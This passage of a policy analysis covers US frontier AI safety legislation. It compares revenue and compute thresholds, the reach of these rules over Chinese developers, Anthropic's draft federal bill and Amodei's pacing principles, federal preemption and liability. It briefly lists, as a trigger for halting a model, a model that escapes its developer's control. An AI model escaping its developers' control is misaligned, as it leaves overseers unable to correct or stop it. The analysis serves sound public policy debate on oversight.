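The laws in force mostly impose financial costs, and these are fairly small. None of the laws imposes a fixed waiting period or limits how fast a company can train its next model. Critics therefore have little evidence that existing American safety law is giving China the lead.

### Thresholds as ability to pay

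A revenue threshold assigns costs according to ability to pay, because it exempts developers that might struggle to cover them. Cesar Fernandez, who manages Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue.

The thresholds vary. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* discussed a threshold of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. By June 2026, the company's *Advanced AI Framework* recommended $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, for developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The spending test matters because a company can spend billions on dangerous models before it has many customers.

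The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, though the lower tier's revenue threshold is very low. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Zhipu spent about $300 million on research in 2024. Three years at that rate would total about $900 million, just short of the lower tier's spending threshold.

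A threshold is a crude way to apply the principle. Under a $500 million rule, a developer with $501 million in revenue must meet every requirement, while one with $499 million is exempt. The relative burden is also heaviest for the smallest developers above the threshold. If the required tests cost $25 million, they would take 5% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.03% from one that earns $81 billion. Tiers reduce these problems, and so can fines that rise with revenue. Anthropic's framework would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue, whereas the FRONTIER Act would cap them at $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That cap is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so a rich company could pay the fine for a while instead of complying.

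Compute thresholds, by contrast, are meant to identify models that might be dangerous, though they also tend to single out wealthy companies. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to them as well. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that developers may eventually need less compute to train a dangerous model, and suggests eventually using a threshold based on what a model can do.

### Whether the rules reach Chinese developers

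On paper, AI laws can cover foreign companies as well as domestic ones. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained the model, with no exception for foreign companies. The FRONTIER Act would count AI spending in "interstate or foreign commerce" toward its threshold (*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office), so a Chinese company couldn't stay under it by spending in China.

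In practice the compute thresholds let many Chinese models through. A common estimate of training compute is

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for training. That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models probably took more, and the EU can also designate a model below its threshold. But a developer that saves compute by distilling a stronger model is more likely to stay below the thresholds, since the calculations used to train the stronger model don't normally count towards its total. The law may then not require that developer to test an ability that the stronger model's developer had to pay to test.

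The revenue thresholds divide Chinese developers roughly by their ability to pay. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi have revenues far above $500 million, while some of the start-ups may still be below that level.

Enforcement is harder against developers with no American presence. If Alibaba sells access to Qwen in California, the state can fine it, and Alibaba has a reason to comply because it could lose business there. A Chinese start-up that publishes weights and has no American office, staff or bank account can ignore a fine. California could not recall the model either, and SB 53 places no duties on an American cloud company that only hosts it. A legislature could extend the duties to hosting companies. That would cover most commercial use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, but not use by people who run them on their own machines.

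It is therefore crucial to the argument about China whether a rule applies to selling a model or to training it. A test that every model must pass before it can be sold in the United States would burden OpenAI and Alibaba alike in that market, although customers in Brazil or India could still buy an untested model. A limit on training would burden only companies whose laboratories American inspectors can visit. The rules that cause the most delay mostly apply to training, and they include most of what Amodei proposed in November.

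### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

In October 2026 Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and have evaluators review them. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent" risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

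Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would certify themselves instead of needing a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. A judge deciding whether to stop a model would have to weigh the harm that stopping it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving it running. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards. Hashim did prefer the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

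Bullock was less critical than most, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that other frontier companies had not done as much. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that weaker emergency powers might make sense to someone who didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and export restrictions had forced it to switch off two models in June. Even so, the government could hardly ever act under the bill Anthropic wrote.

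Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the damage threshold came from California law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met it. The draft also sets a much higher bar with the same numbers. That law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for, while the draft would require the government to show that one was imminent before a judge could stop the model. Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws, and that ideas about pacing were too new for the draft.

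Amodei published those ideas on 30 November as five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, not just before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and the government could block both release and internal training if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
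4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new frontier model to help build later ones.
5. A company whose models passed certain levels of capability could not train or deploy them further unless its safeguards had improved to match.

| Question | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | A judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | The government, by a defined administrative process |
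| How bad must the risk be? | Imminent, with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable", not yet defined |
| Who tests? | Evaluators that register themselves and that companies may pay | Agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Is there a compulsory wait? | No | 60 to 90 days |
| Do safeguards limit the pace? | No | Yes |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides several kinds | States can go further in most areas |

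The principles would place a far greater burden on the companies than the draft would, mostly in time. The comparison slightly favors Amodei because his proposal is what he calls "an early outline", which, unlike a bill, doesn't have to define "unacceptable".

As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the time lost would depend on how useful the new model is for research. If the model would let researchers work 20% faster, a 60-day wait would lose 10 days of progress and a 90-day wait 15. If it would double their speed, the waits would lose 30 and 45 days. A company that finished two such models a year would lose 20 to 30 days a year with the 20% speedup and 60 to 90 with the doubling. A loss of 60 to 90 days is 28% to 42% of a seven-month lead over China. A qualified agency could also extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

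The 60-day wait would affect some companies more than others. Freedom Bunker, which opposes the plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. If each qualified as a new frontier model and Google finished them shortly before release, the wait would have kept Google from using any of the four to help build the others.

Amodei wants Congress to pass these rules and, at the same time, tighten export controls through the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). But Congress could impose the wait and leave the chip loopholes open, in which case American companies would bear the cost without the protection that is supposed to make it affordable.

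### Objections from both sides

The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also complains that rules to control AI would entrench the companies rich enough to follow them. His first complaint is a fair warning, but it doesn't account for Anthropic's June framework, in which the company suggests that the agency should have to go to court, act only on listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike.

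Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. This is a real problem in a small field, whatever Anthropic's motives. The June framework proposed to address it by having companies pay into a common fund and assigning evaluators at random in important cases. Random assignment would also help with cost, because a developer couldn't choose the cheapest and most lenient auditor. The October draft contained no such protection, and Cimino said Anthropic was still considering the options.

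Other critics want the companies to give up much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to let the Department of Energy test them before release, with steep daily fines for developers that refused (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) mentions proposals to tax AI companies heavily. A tax would match companies' ability to pay better than any of the other instruments, since a government can set it in proportion to income or revenue and it takes no time from research. It would make AI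 safer only if the government spent the money on safety or designed the tax to discourage dangerous work.

### Who gets to make the rules

After the moratorium failed, the Trump administration tried to restrain the states without a new law. In December 2025 it ordered the creation of a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). But the administration can still discourage states from passing them. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, with the same $500 million threshold for the heaviest duties.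 The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

Industry's main argument for preemption is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The argument concerns hospitals, shops and software firms that use AI, and has very little bearing on safety tests at Anthropic.

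The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, adds that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible for rules on chatbots and children's privacy, but the frontier laws exempt small businesses from their main duties. A company with billions in revenue can afford to send similar reports to California, New York and Illinois. Complying with several states' laws would become a serious burden for frontier developers if states adopted different waiting periods or conflicting tests, but none of these three has done so.

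Opponents of preemption argue that Congress acts slowly. A House draft of June 2026 would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan's office published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws and make federal law a minimum. Amodei now also supports a federal minimum.

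This moves the cost back towards the companies and makes it harder to win their support for the bill. Cimino says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. Those members will have less influence from January, because the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass.

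### Liability

Liability makes companies pay in proportion to the harm they cause, and no official has to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile. In his November essay, Amodei says that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety rules should not protect them from lawsuits (thezvi quotes the passage and agrees). SB 813, by contrast, would have given certified developers a defence in court.

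Some opponents of new rules also support liability. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 preemption proposal, would have kept ordinary liability law, added some disclosure duties and barred several kinds of state AI law for three years. It argues that people can already sue over harm from AI, so holding companies accountable doesn't require a new law.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A company that could pay the full amount should be willing to spend up to $10 million to remove the risk. A start-up with $50 million to lose has a financial reason to spend at most $50,000, although its model is just as dangerous. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover such risks. Even Anthropic couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed millions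 of people, so it too would have too little financial reason to prevent one.

Lawsuits can also delay AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Such an order could delay OpenAI more than any frontier law now in force. Anthropic's October draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make such orders harder to get than they are today.

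Liability is also the instrument least likely to reach a Chinese start-up. An American victim would first have to show that a particular open-weight model had caused the harm, perhaps after someone else had modified it, and then persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment. Alibaba has property and customers abroad that a court could reach, but a small developer with no assets outside China could probably ignore the ruling.
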